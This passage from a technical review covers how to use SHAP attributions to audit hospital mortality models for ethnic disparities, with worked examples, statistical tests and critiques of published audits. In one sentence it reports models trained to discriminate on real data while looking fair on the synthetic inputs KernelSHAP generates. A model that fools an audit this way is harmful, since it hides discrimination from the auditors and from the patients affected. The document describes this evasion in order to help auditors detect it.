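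In a linear model, the SHAP values of the 0/1 ethnicity columns add up to the SHAP value of ethnicity as a single feature. In a model with interactions they often don't, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls summing them "generally not justified". Suppose a model adds 12 percentage points of risk only when the "White" column is 0, the "Black" column is 1 and lactate is high, and the baseline is a White patient with normal lactate. For a Black patient with high lactate, the three columns share the 12 points equally, so ethnicity gets 8 in total and lactate gets 4. If ethnicity is treated as one feature, ethnicity and lactate get 6 each.

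The correct approach is to treat the ethnicity columns as a single player, so that they are all known or all unknown together. If an auditor needs a value for each column, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that keeps the columns of one feature together in every ordering. The columns' Owen values add up to the value of ethnicity as one feature.

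### Merging categories

Merging ethnic groups can make ethnicity seem irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues used census data on 25,524 people in Virginia to predict who had public health insurance. When they put White and Black people in one category, and Asian and other people in another, the importance of race fell close to zero. For 98% of people, the SHAP values still added up to the outcome that the model originally predicted, so checking the explanations against the predictions would not have revealed the change. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal and that merging the groups diluted it.

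Grouping ages into bands has a similar effect. For one person in an income model, replacing exact age with 12 equal bands cut the size of age's SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping ages changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for 46% to 100% of people, depending on the setup, it changed the SHAP value of age by more than the 95th percentile of the random variation between repeated runs. Ethnic groups in hospital data differ in age, so age bands can affect one group's explanations more than another's. An auditor who receives only grouped ages can't detect this and should ask for the original values.

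### Which patients to compare with

A SHAP value explains why a prediction differs from a baseline set by the background data, so changing the background changes what the prediction is compared with. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore advises choosing the background according to the comparison the user wants to make. The last two columns of the table below show the SHAP value of the yes/no ethnicity feature in the linear model.

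| Background | Question | Members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | Why does this patient's risk differ from the average patient's? | +0.9*b* | −0.1*b* |
| The patient's own group | Why does it differ from the average in the same ethnic group? | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone outside the group, as a reference group | Why does it differ from the average in the reference group? | +*b* | 0 |
| Survivors | Why does it differ from the average survivor's? | +0.91*b* | −0.09*b* |

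The survivors' row assumes death rates of 20% for members and 10% for everyone else, so members make up 9% of survivors. The change for ethnicity is small, but it would be larger for features such as lactate that differ sharply between patients who die and those who survive.

Comparing patients with their own group is useful in clinical practice. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) explains the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. When the background is the general population, his age and sex account for most of his high predicted risk. A doctor is more likely to compare him with other men over 60, and with that background the explanation no longer depends on his being older than most people. For a patient over 75 with high lactate in the toy model from the first section, changing the background from all patients to those over 75 lowers the SHAP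 value of age from +14 to 0 and raises that of lactate from +16 to +20.

For a group audit, however, each patient's own group is an unsuitable background. Every feature's mean signed SHAP value is then zero in every group, just as it is over the whole population when everyone is the background. The baseline also differs between groups, so the differences in these means no longer add up to the gap in predicted risk.

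Using a reference group as the background data keeps that split and makes it easier to read. In a linear model, the reference group's mean signed SHAP values are then zero, so the other group's are the attribution gaps themselves. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues for comparing candidates with the group that has the higher success rate, on the grounds that a population mean confuses belonging to a group with biased treatment. With the population mean, the ethnicity feature gets a SHAP value of −0.1*b* even for the majority. But the argument doesn't transfer easily to mortality models. A high score is favourable in hiring, while a low predicted risk of death can mean either that a patient is well or that the model has missed how ill the patient is. Using a reference group also makes one ethnic group the norm for all the others.

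Some analysts choose the background by outcome. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared two backgrounds for a clinical mortality model, one in which 8.8% of patients had died and one in which half had. The ranking of features varied, although the most important ones, such as age and blood urea nitrogen, stayed largely the same. The balanced background removed most of the points that didn't fit the general trend, such as older patients whose age seemed to lower their risk. Its drawback for a group audit is that it compares patients with a population that doesn't exist. If death rates differ between ethnic groups, balancing also changes the ethnic mix of the background.

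Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object in *VARSHAP* to any background data drawn from the whole population, because a patient's SHAP values then depend partly on how the model behaves for very different patients. Their method makes small random changes to the patient's values and measures how much less the prediction varies when a feature is held fixed. This gives the strength of a feature's local effect but not its direction, so it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions for a group.

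### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The calculations so far used marginal (interventional) SHAP, which fills in unknown features regardless of the patient's known features. Conditional (observational) SHAP averages only over values that are plausible given the known features. The two methods give the same values when features are independent, but clinical features rarely are.

Conditional SHAP can give ethnicity a nonzero value even when the model doesn't use it as an input. In the linear model from the previous section, lactate has a coefficient of 0.2 per unit, and mean lactate is 2.85 in the small group and 2.0 overall. Suppose lactate is the model's only input, and the auditor adds recorded ethnicity to the features being explained. For a patient in the small group with a lactate of 4, the prediction is 0.2 × (4 − 2.0) = 0.40 above the baseline.

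| Order | Credit to ethnicity | Credit to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, then lactate | 0.2 × (2.85 − 2.0) = +0.17 | 0.2 × (4 − 2.85) = +0.23 |
| Lactate, then ethnicity | 0 | +0.40 |
| Conditional SHAP value | +0.085 | +0.315 |

When ethnicity becomes known first, the expected lactate rises to the group's mean, which raises the expected prediction. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity 0 and lactate 0.40, because changing ethnicity alone would not change the prediction.

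Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using conditional SHAP to detect models that depend on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates, but note that simply checking the correlations can also reveal this. In the lactate example, though, ethnicity would get the same credit whether the small group's lactate was higher because its patients were sicker or because staff measured it later in their illness. Conditional SHAP shows that the model's predictions carry information about ethnicity, but an auditor still has to find out why.

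Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's most important features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP sometimes gave high ranks to features that the model didn't use. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a cancer drug, conditional SHAP ranked more of the true genes near the top, because it shares credit among correlated genes, including those that a sparse model leaves out.

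The main argument against marginal SHAP is that it mixes values from different patients and can create impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure of 80 with a mean pressure of 110. The model has never seen such combinations, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that its behaviour on them can inflate the importance of correlated features. Dishonest developers can also use them to hide discrimination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes how Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on real data but did not discriminate on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

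Conditional SHAP is difficult to use in practice because it requires estimating how every set of unknown features depends on the known ones. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that few patients, or none, match exactly on several continuous measurements, and that the available approximations are hard to check. Estimation is hardest for small ethnic groups, because they have the fewest patients.

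The effect of this choice varies between datasets. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* reports a 2026 comparison in which the two methods agreed moderately to well on the ranking of features, with rank correlations from 0.47 to 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). The largest changes were in strongly correlated features. On simulated data with correlated features, marginal sampling identified the true pair of interacting features more accurately. The paper recommends using marginal sampling by default and reporting both methods when correlations are strong. Sarpong and Commey also recommend marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. TreeSHAP can calculate a version of either, and its default has changed between releases, so an audit should state which one it used.

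The two methods complement each other in an ethnicity audit. A marginal SHAP value of zero for ethnicity shows that the model doesn't use the ethnicity entry, but predictions can still differ between groups through related inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that checking only the protected feature's SHAP values tests demographic parity exactly for a linear model with independent features, but not when the features are dependent.

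In a Dutch study, *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) used conditional SHAP to compare patients of Dutch and non-Western migration background in a model that predicts hospital admission. The diagnosis group for cancer had a group importance of 57.3 for Dutch patients and 37.6 for non-Western patients. Parsons and colleagues attribute part of the gap to prevalence, since 5.6% of Dutch patients and 2.6% of non-Western patients had such a diagnosis. A diagnosis is a yes/no feature like the ethnicity feature above, so even with conditional SHAP its group importance depends on how common it is as well as on its coefficient.

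### Log-odds and probability

Many mortality models add up their features' effects in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death, and then convert the total to a probability. How much a given change in log-odds changes the probability depends on the starting risk. Adding 1 raises a risk of 2% to about 5%, and a risk of 30% to about 54%. The effect shrinks again near certainty. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

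A difference in base rates can therefore look like a difference in which features the model relies on. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds for metastatic cancer, which 3% of patients have, and 0.5 for being over 65, which half of patients are. These proportions are the same in two ethnic groups, and the two features are independent. For a younger patient without cancer, the predicted risk is 5% in group A and 20% in group B, because everyone in group B has some further risk factor. Using each group as its own background gives these group importances:

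| | Log-odds, both groups | Probability, group A | Probability, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic cancer | 0.17 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Over 65 | 0.25 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |

On the log-odds scale, age ranks first in both groups, with no gap between them. On the probability scale, cancer ranks first in group A and age in group B. The model applies the same coefficients to everybody, and this difference in ranking comes entirely from the groups' base rates. When the starting risk is low, a small increase in log-odds adds very little probability, while the large increase from cancer still adds a lot.

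*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* found that a feature's SHAP value can have opposite signs on the log-odds and probability scales, and that the most important feature can differ between them. The baselines differ too, because the average of the log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows the ranking of important features changing when the same explanations are converted from log-odds to probability.

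Log-odds are better for checking whether a model of this kind treats a feature the same way in both groups. Probability is better for measuring how much a feature changes the risk that a clinician sees. It is also better for dividing the gap in mean predicted risk among the features, because on the log-odds scale the signed attribution gaps add up to the difference in mean log-odds instead.

### The opioid-treatment model

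Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied models that predict whether a patient on medication for opioid addiction will leave outpatient treatment early. They used 366,825 American treatment episodes, 84% for White patients and 16% for Black patients. Race was an influential feature in their best model, which was tree-based. The SHAP values for race mostly raised the predicted risk of leaving early for Black patients and mostly lowered it for White patients.

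The positive values for Black patients and the negative values for White patients are one finding, because the opposite signs come from centring alone. Suppose the model's prediction is higher by an amount *d* for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients. With all patients as background, Black patients get +0.84*d* and White patients get −0.16*d*, for any positive *d*. The values for Black patients are about five times larger in magnitude only because of the group sizes. With White patients as background, the values would be *d* for Black patients and 0 for White patients.

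Centring doesn't determine which group gets the positive values or how large *d* is. The outcomes give a sense of scale. Early dropout ended 60.2% of Black patients' episodes and 53.0% of White patients', a difference of 7.1 percentage points. If race accounted for all of that difference in an additive model, its SHAP values would be about +6.0 points for Black patients and −1.1 for White patients. Values much further from zero would suggest that the model exaggerates the difference.

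The error rates give stronger evidence of a problem than the signs do. Among patients who did not drop out early, the model wrongly flagged roughly 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. Together with the rates of correct flags, this implies that it flagged about 70% of all Black patients and 44% of all White patients, a far larger gap than in actual dropout. Part of the excess may come from the threshold. The model's AUROC is only a moderate 0.69, so many predictions probably lie close together, and a modest shift can move many patients across the threshold.

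Wang and colleagues also trained models without race, ethnicity and the other sensitive features. Overall performance barely changed, and the gaps between groups remained. Because these models don't use race, its marginal SHAP value is zero, and an auditor who looked only at that value would wrongly conclude that the gaps were gone. Conditional SHAP could still give race a nonzero value through features that differ between the groups, such as employment and type of drug use.

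### Recommended settings

1. Use one background for everyone, drawn at random from all test patients. The signed attribution gaps then add up to the gap in mean prediction, and the coding of ethnicity doesn't affect the result. Add a second run with a reference group if the question is how patients differ from that group.
2. Avoid a baseline of zero, because the code 0 has no clinical meaning and reversing it can move all the credit from one group to another.
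3. Store ethnicity as one column per category and treat the columns as a single feature. If the software can't do that, sum their SHAP values for each patient before taking absolute values, and say so, because the sum is only approximate when the model has interactions.
4. Keep the ethnic categories and the clinical measurements as detailed as the model's own inputs, since merging can hide a feature's importance without noticeably changing the predictions.
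5. Use marginal SHAP for the main analysis, because it credits only features that the model uses. Add conditional SHAP, with recorded ethnicity as an extra feature, to check whether other features carry information about ethnicity.
6. Compare feature rankings between groups on the log-odds scale if the model adds up its effects there, so that different base rates don't create a false difference. Use the probability scale to split the gap in predicted risk.
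7. Read signed group means as differences between groups. With all patients as background, their signs and sizes within each group depend on group size.
8. Report every one of these settings. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, and as a fault only when researchers don't state the baseline or present the result as the only possible one.

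## Testing whether a difference between groups is more than noise

A feature almost never has exactly the same group importance in two ethnic groups, so an auditor has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The noise has three sources, each with its own check.

| Source of noise | What the auditor repeats | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients in a group | Drawing patients from each group (the bootstrap) | Model and SHAP values |
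| Model changes when retrained | Training, with new random seeds and new splits of the data | SHAP settings |
| Approximate SHAP calculation | The SHAP calculation, with new random draws | Model and patients |

A claim about the one model a hospital uses needs the checks for patient numbers and approximation. Retraining matters if the claim is about what training on these data tends to produce, or if the gap is supposed to persist after the next update. A claim about how illness itself relates to death is harder to support, because errors in the fitted model carry over into the estimate. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, point out that no earlier method gave valid confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP values for this kind of claim, and they provide one that corrects for these errors.

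### Few patients in a group

The test set in *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows the size problem. It had 13,546 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 14.5% died. The table applies that death rate to every group. Its last column gives the smallest gap in group importance from White patients that would be significant at the 5% level, in standard deviations of the feature's absolute SHAP values.

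| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,297 | 1,058 | – |
| Other | 4,022 | 583 | 0.04 |
| Black | 2,073 | 301 | 0.05 |
| Asian | 154 | 22 | 0.16 |

The last column is 1.96 times the standard error of the gap, $s\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}$, where *s* is the standard deviation. The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so having ten times as many White patients would reduce the value for Asian patients by only about 1%.

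Analyses of missed deaths use only the patients who died, which would leave about 22 Asian patients. With so few patients, the smallest significant gap in group importance rises to 0.42 standard deviations. If the model identified 11 of the 22 deaths, the 95% interval for its true positive rate would run from roughly 30% to 70%.

The bootstrap measures this noise without assuming a formula:

1. Keep the table of SHAP values from the audit.
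2. From each group, draw as many patients as the group has, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the attribution gap.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval.

The bootstrap is less reliable for rare diagnoses. Suppose 3% of patients in every group have metastatic cancer, and an additive model adds *b* to their predictions. A sample of 154 patients from one group would usually include between one and nine with the diagnosis. The diagnosis's importance for the group would be 0.036*b* with one such patient and 0.085*b* with nine, more than a twofold difference from chance alone. If the sample included nobody with cancer, the bootstrap would show no variation in this importance, because it only redraws patients already in the sample.

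### A model that changes when retrained

Retraining can change which features a model relies on while its accuracy stays about the same. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives an example from the Framingham heart data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model, but ranked at the bottom in some others trained on resampled versions of the same data.

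Correlated features are the main cause of unstable SHAP rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they warn that SHAP audits for discrimination through proxy features are unreliable for this reason.

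When features are correlated, retraining a model can change attribution gaps as well as rankings. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), for example, both reflect kidney function. Suppose both are on average 0.5 standardised units higher in group B. One training run gives creatinine a coefficient of 0.2 and BUN a coefficient of zero, and another does the reverse. The signed attribution gap for creatinine is then 0.10 in the first model and zero in the second. If the auditor adds each patient's SHAP values for the two features before comparing groups, the gap is 0.10 in both models. Adding the SHAP values of correlated features removes much of the instability, but the total doesn't show which feature the model used.

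Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models with different seeds. To compare two features, the auditor calculates the difference in their importance in each model, then divides the mean difference by its standard error. A result below 1.96 means that the order of the two features is unstable. Averaging the SHAP importances of 25 or more models reduced the rate of reversed rankings to below 1%, but the average describes the set of models, and the hospital uses only one.

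Retraining a model with only the random seed changed shows how much of a gap between groups is arbitrary, and retraining it on new splits of the data also shows how much depends on which patients were in the training set. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures these two sources of variation separately in predictions for heart attack patients. It reports more variation for neural networks than for logistic regression, and the variation from new splits shrank as the training set grew.

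With repeated splits, the usual standard error is too small because the training sets share most of their patients. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a corrected variance for the average of *k* refits:

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the result across refits. With the recommended 15 refits and a 70/30 split, the term in brackets is 0.067 + 0.43 = 0.50. Without the correction it would be 0.067, and the confidence interval would be 2.7 times too narrow.

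Their simulations also show that filling in each missing value once, for example with the average, makes confidence intervals for SHAP importance too narrow, because the software treats the filled-in value as a measurement. Filling in the data several times and pooling the results gave intervals whose coverage was much closer to the stated 95%. They used 10 filled-in datasets when 10% of values were missing and 40 when 40% were.

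### Approximate SHAP values

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured approximation noise in SHAP values for a neural network that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III data. They recalculated the values with 100 random background samples of each size. Increasing the background from 100 patients, the size the SHAP documentation suggests, to 1,000 cut the variance of the SHAP values for age by a factor of nearly 14. The feature ranking still changed between runs, mostly in the middle.

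How estimation error affects an attribution gap depends on its source. In a linear model, a new background sample changes the baseline, which alters group importance but not the signed gap. KernelSHAP also samples sets of features, which adds separate errors for each patient. These errors largely cancel in a signed mean, but they inflate group importance because absolute values can't cancel. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, its group importance will be about 0.8σ.

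The standard deviation of the gap across ten runs with new random draws measures this noise. If it is less than a tenth of the bootstrap standard error, it adds at most about 0.5% to the total error and can be ignored. Otherwise, using more background patients or more sampled feature sets will reduce it. TreeSHAP doesn't sample sets of features, so only its background needs checking.

### A permutation test for an attribution gap

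A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if ethnicity labels were unrelated to the SHAP values. For one feature and two groups:

1. Calculate the gap in group importance and divide it by its standard error, $\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}$, using each group's own standard deviation.
2. Shuffle the ethnicity labels among the patients of both groups, keeping the group sizes. Each patient's SHAP values stay with the patient.
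3. Recalculate the standardised gap from the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,001 to get the p-value.

A test for a difference between groups needs to divide the difference by its standard error. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) simulated a classifier with the same false negative rate in two groups of 200 people, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other had the outcome. A 5% test should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The plain permutation test did so 12.2% of the time, a basic bootstrap 10.8%, and the standardised permutation test, which divides by the standard error, 4.9%.

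The error can be much larger with the unequal group sizes found in hospital data. Suppose the SHAP values of the 154 Asian patients have twice the standard deviation of those of the 7,297 White patients. Shuffling makes the small group almost entirely White, so the shuffled gaps vary only about half as much as the real gap would. A plain test would then give a false positive about 31% of the time.

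The test is of little use for the SHAP values of recorded ethnicity itself. In an additive model, everyone in a group has the same SHAP value for ethnicity, so any nonzero coefficient separates the groups perfectly and gives a tiny p-value. Retraining the model is a better check because it shows whether the coefficient keeps its sign and size.

### Testing many features and groups

Comparing 20 features between White patients and three other groups takes 60 tests. If no real differences existed, a 5% threshold would still produce three significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/60 = 0.00083. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It never finds fewer significant differences than Bonferroni.

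Stricter thresholds require more shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no gap could pass the Bonferroni threshold for 60 tests.

Both corrections lose sensitivity when there are many tests. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) note this in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* for comparisons between every pair of features. An alternative is to record the largest standardised gap among all features in each shuffle and count an observed gap as significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. This method is less strict when features are correlated, because their gaps tend to rise and fall together. The 5% limit then covers all features for one pair of groups, and Holm's method can handle the remaining comparisons between groups.

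### The Alzheimer's study

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, trained a tree-based model to find undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease in the records of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health. To compare SHAP explanations between groups, they sampled 100 patients without a diagnosis from each of the White, African American, Hispanic Latino and East Asian groups.

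The study compared the absolute SHAP values of the top 20 features between White patients and each other group, using Mann–Whitney tests with Bonferroni correction. Most features showed no significant difference, except cancer screening, the length of the patient's record and "other immunological findings". The study also tested whether the correlation between feature values and SHAP values differed between groups, by shuffling the ethnicity labels 1,000 times. The p-values were 0.84 for African American, 0.43 for Hispanic Latino and 0.20 for East Asian patients. The study concluded that there was no meaningful variation between groups and that this supported the fairness of the model.

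The sample is too small for that conclusion. If the correction covered all 60 comparisons, a test with 100 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller gaps. A full test set, which was a tenth of the data, would have held about 565 African American and 6,800 White patients without a diagnosis. Using all of them would have lowered the detectable gap to about 0.2 standard deviations. The study trained models on 1,000 random splits but compared SHAP values on only one test set, so the comparison doesn't show whether the three differences, or the absence of others, would recur in other test sets.

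The Mann–Whitney test ranks the patients of both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so it doesn't compare means. If a few patients with a rare diagnosis have very large SHAP values, group importance can differ a lot while the ranks hardly change. *CLE-SH* (2024), a software package for analysing SHAP values, includes both this test and the t-test, which compares means.

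### Showing that two groups are alike

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no gap, but they may be equally compatible with a large one, particularly in a small group. In an equivalence test, the auditor instead has to show that the gap is smaller than a stated margin.

Before seeing the results, the auditor, ideally with clinicians, sets the margin at the largest gap that would make no practical difference. Two one-sided tests then check whether the gap is above the negative margin and below the positive one. Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between these two limits.

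Suppose lactate has a group importance of about 0.20 on the log-odds scale, its absolute SHAP values have a standard deviation of 0.20 in every group, and the margin is ±0.04. The table shows what an observed gap of 0.02 would mean for different group sizes.

| Comparison | Group sizes | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 7,297 and 2,073 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes |
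| White and Asian | 7,297 and 154 | −0.007 to 0.047 | No | Not shown |
| White and Asian, deaths only | 1,058 and 22 | −0.051 to 0.091 | No | Not shown |
| Samples as in the Alzheimer's study | 100 and 100 | −0.027 to 0.067 | No | Not shown |

The gap for Black patients is statistically significant but too small to matter. A gap of the same size for Asian patients isn't significant, but the true gap could exceed the equivalence margin. With 100 patients per group, the confidence interval is so wide that even an observed gap of zero would not show equivalence.

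A study can claim that all 60 gaps are within the margin only if each one passes its test at the 5% level. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because a single failure rules out the claim.

### Reporting direction, uncertainty and stability

Most SHAP charts rank features by importance without showing the uncertainty. Which models look most stable can also depend on how stability is measured. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares 20 retrained versions of several models. Over all 47 features, a linear model had the most stable rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree-based models. But the tree-based models kept largely the same top five features, while a neural network often replaced two or three of its five. An audit that reports only a rank correlation over all features can therefore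 miss changes at the top, or mostly measure reordering among features that hardly matter.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose replacing the ranking with a table. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, using only those features. For each feature, the table gives:

- its SHAP importance and rank
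- its regression coefficient, which shows the direction of the effect
- a standard error, confidence interval and p-value for the coefficient
- a stability score, from repeating the regression on bootstrap samples, where 1 means no change

The table also gives how much of the variation in the model's predictions the regression reproduces. In a model of Californian house prices, median income ranked first by SHAP importance, with a coefficient of 0.78 and a stability score of 0.99. Average occupancy ranked second, but its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07 and a stability score of 0.15. The ranking alone would have shown both as important, but only income had a clear direction.

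*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) instead gives each SHAP value as an interval, which is meant to indicate how much the value would vary if the model were retrained, without retraining it.

Kim and colleagues tested the φ-table only on models that predict a quantity, not a yes-or-no outcome such as death, and they leave tables for subgroups to future work. The φ-table's p-values also don't account for the earlier selection of features by SHAP importance. An auditor who makes one table per ethnic group should include every group's top features in all the tables, because selecting features by global importance would leave out those that matter mainly in a small group.

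## What audits of mortality models have found

Researchers have compared ethnic groups in mortality models by averaging attribution scores within groups, by asking a language model which factors it considered, by retraining a model with and without race, and by attributing changes in fairness to features. None of the four audits described here reports SHAP values for each ethnic group with a background of real patients and an estimate of noise. Several of their findings look different after accounting for the settings and group sizes.

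### Five deep models on MIMIC-IV

*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) is the earliest of the four audits and the journal version of the MIMIC-IF preprint. Its data cover 43,005 intensive care stays of between 12 hours and 10 days by patients aged 15 or over, 7.4% of whom died in hospital. For each hour of the first day, the data contain 164 features: 122 measurements and treatments, five demographic features, four from the admission record and 33 yes/no flags for other illnesses.

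The chronic illness flags look unreliable. In the summary table in Meng and colleagues' preprint, 0.3% of patients have hypertension and none has depression, which is implausible for intensive care. A model without usable information on chronic illness may use age, insurance or ethnicity as a rough substitute.

Meng and colleagues trained five neural networks. AutoInt uses a summary of the day's readings, and the other four use the hourly sequence. Those four are an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a Transformer, and IMV-LSTM, a variant of the LSTM with built-in importance weights. On the test patients, AUROC ranged from 0.901 for AutoInt to 0.955 for IMV-LSTM.

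### The removal test

Nobody knows the true importance of each feature in models like these, so Meng and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods with a removal test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. For each patient, rank all 3,936 inputs (164 features × 24 hours) by attribution score.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average from the training data, for training and test patients alike.
3. Retrain the model on the altered data and measure its performance.
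4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and calculate the area under the curve of performance against the share removed.

A good ranking puts the most useful information first, so performance drops quickly when information is removed in that order, and the area is small. The table gives the areas for AUROC for some methods.

| Method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
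| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |
| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.887 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Random ranking | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |

ArchDetect did best on every model. It starts from an input of all zeros, sets one feature to the patient's value, and squares the change in the prediction per unit of that feature. The three SHAP-type methods did much worse. GradientSHAP achieved about half of ArchDetect's improvement over a random ranking of features on IMV-LSTM, but only a tenth on the Transformer. Shapley sampling, which estimates SHAP values from a sample of random feature orders, was about as good as a random ranking on four of the models and worse than a random ranking on AutoInt.

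The settings of the SHAP-type methods may explain part of this. Their baselines were random numbers between 0 and 1 rather than values from real patients. With 3,936 inputs, Shapley sampling also needs many random orderings of them to give stable values, and Meng and colleagues don't report how many they used.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model uses the heart rate at 10 a.m. and ignores the almost identical reading at 11 a.m. SHAP correctly gives all the credit to the first reading. When that reading is removed and the model is retrained, it can use the second one and perform just as well, so the explanation gets a low score. Auditors need to know what the existing model uses, and a low score on this test doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about that.

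The test also pooled all patients, 68% of whom were White, so it does not show whether any method is equally accurate for smaller groups.

ArchDetect's lists of the 50 most important features overlapped heavily between models. Together, the lists contained 26 of the 37 features used in six established severity scores. But lactate was in the top 50 only for IMV-LSTM, the most accurate model. The lists also contained demographic features, so Meng and colleagues then examined fairness.

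### Why ethnicity ranked highest for White patients

Meng and colleagues averaged the absolute attribution scores of the patients in each group and ranked each demographic feature against the other features. They did this for the four sequence models and all 11 attribution methods, and pooled the results from all the methods in one chart per feature. Ethnicity ranked higher for White patients than for other ethnic groups, sex ranked higher for men than for women, and age ranked highest for patients aged 78 or over. Meng and colleagues found the age result intuitive, since old age is a strong predictor of death, but could not explain why the models would use ethnicity more for one ethnic group than for another.

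One possible explanation is how ethnicity was coded. The paper doesn't describe the coding, and there appears to be no public code to check. However, the tabular version of the data has 409 columns: three summaries of each of the 122 time-varying features, one extra for urine output, and one for each of the other 42 features. That leaves a single column for ethnicity, so each category was probably stored as a number.

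The numbers used to code the categories are unknown, but common Python tools assign them in alphabetical order by default. The eight ethnicity labels run from "American Indian/Alaska Native" to "White", so White would get the highest number. Male ("M") would get a higher number than female ("F"), and the oldest patients have the highest ages. For ethnicity, sex and age, the group with the greatest importance would be the one with the highest number.

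As the earlier linear examples showed, many attribution methods give a feature more credit the further its value is from the baseline. With codes from 0 to 7 and a random baseline between 0 and 1, a White patient's code is at least 6 away from the baseline and an Asian patient's at most 1. White patients would still rank first if the codes were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because their average distance from the baseline would be 0.50, compared with 0.38 for Asian, 0.30 for Black and 0.26 for Hispanic patients.

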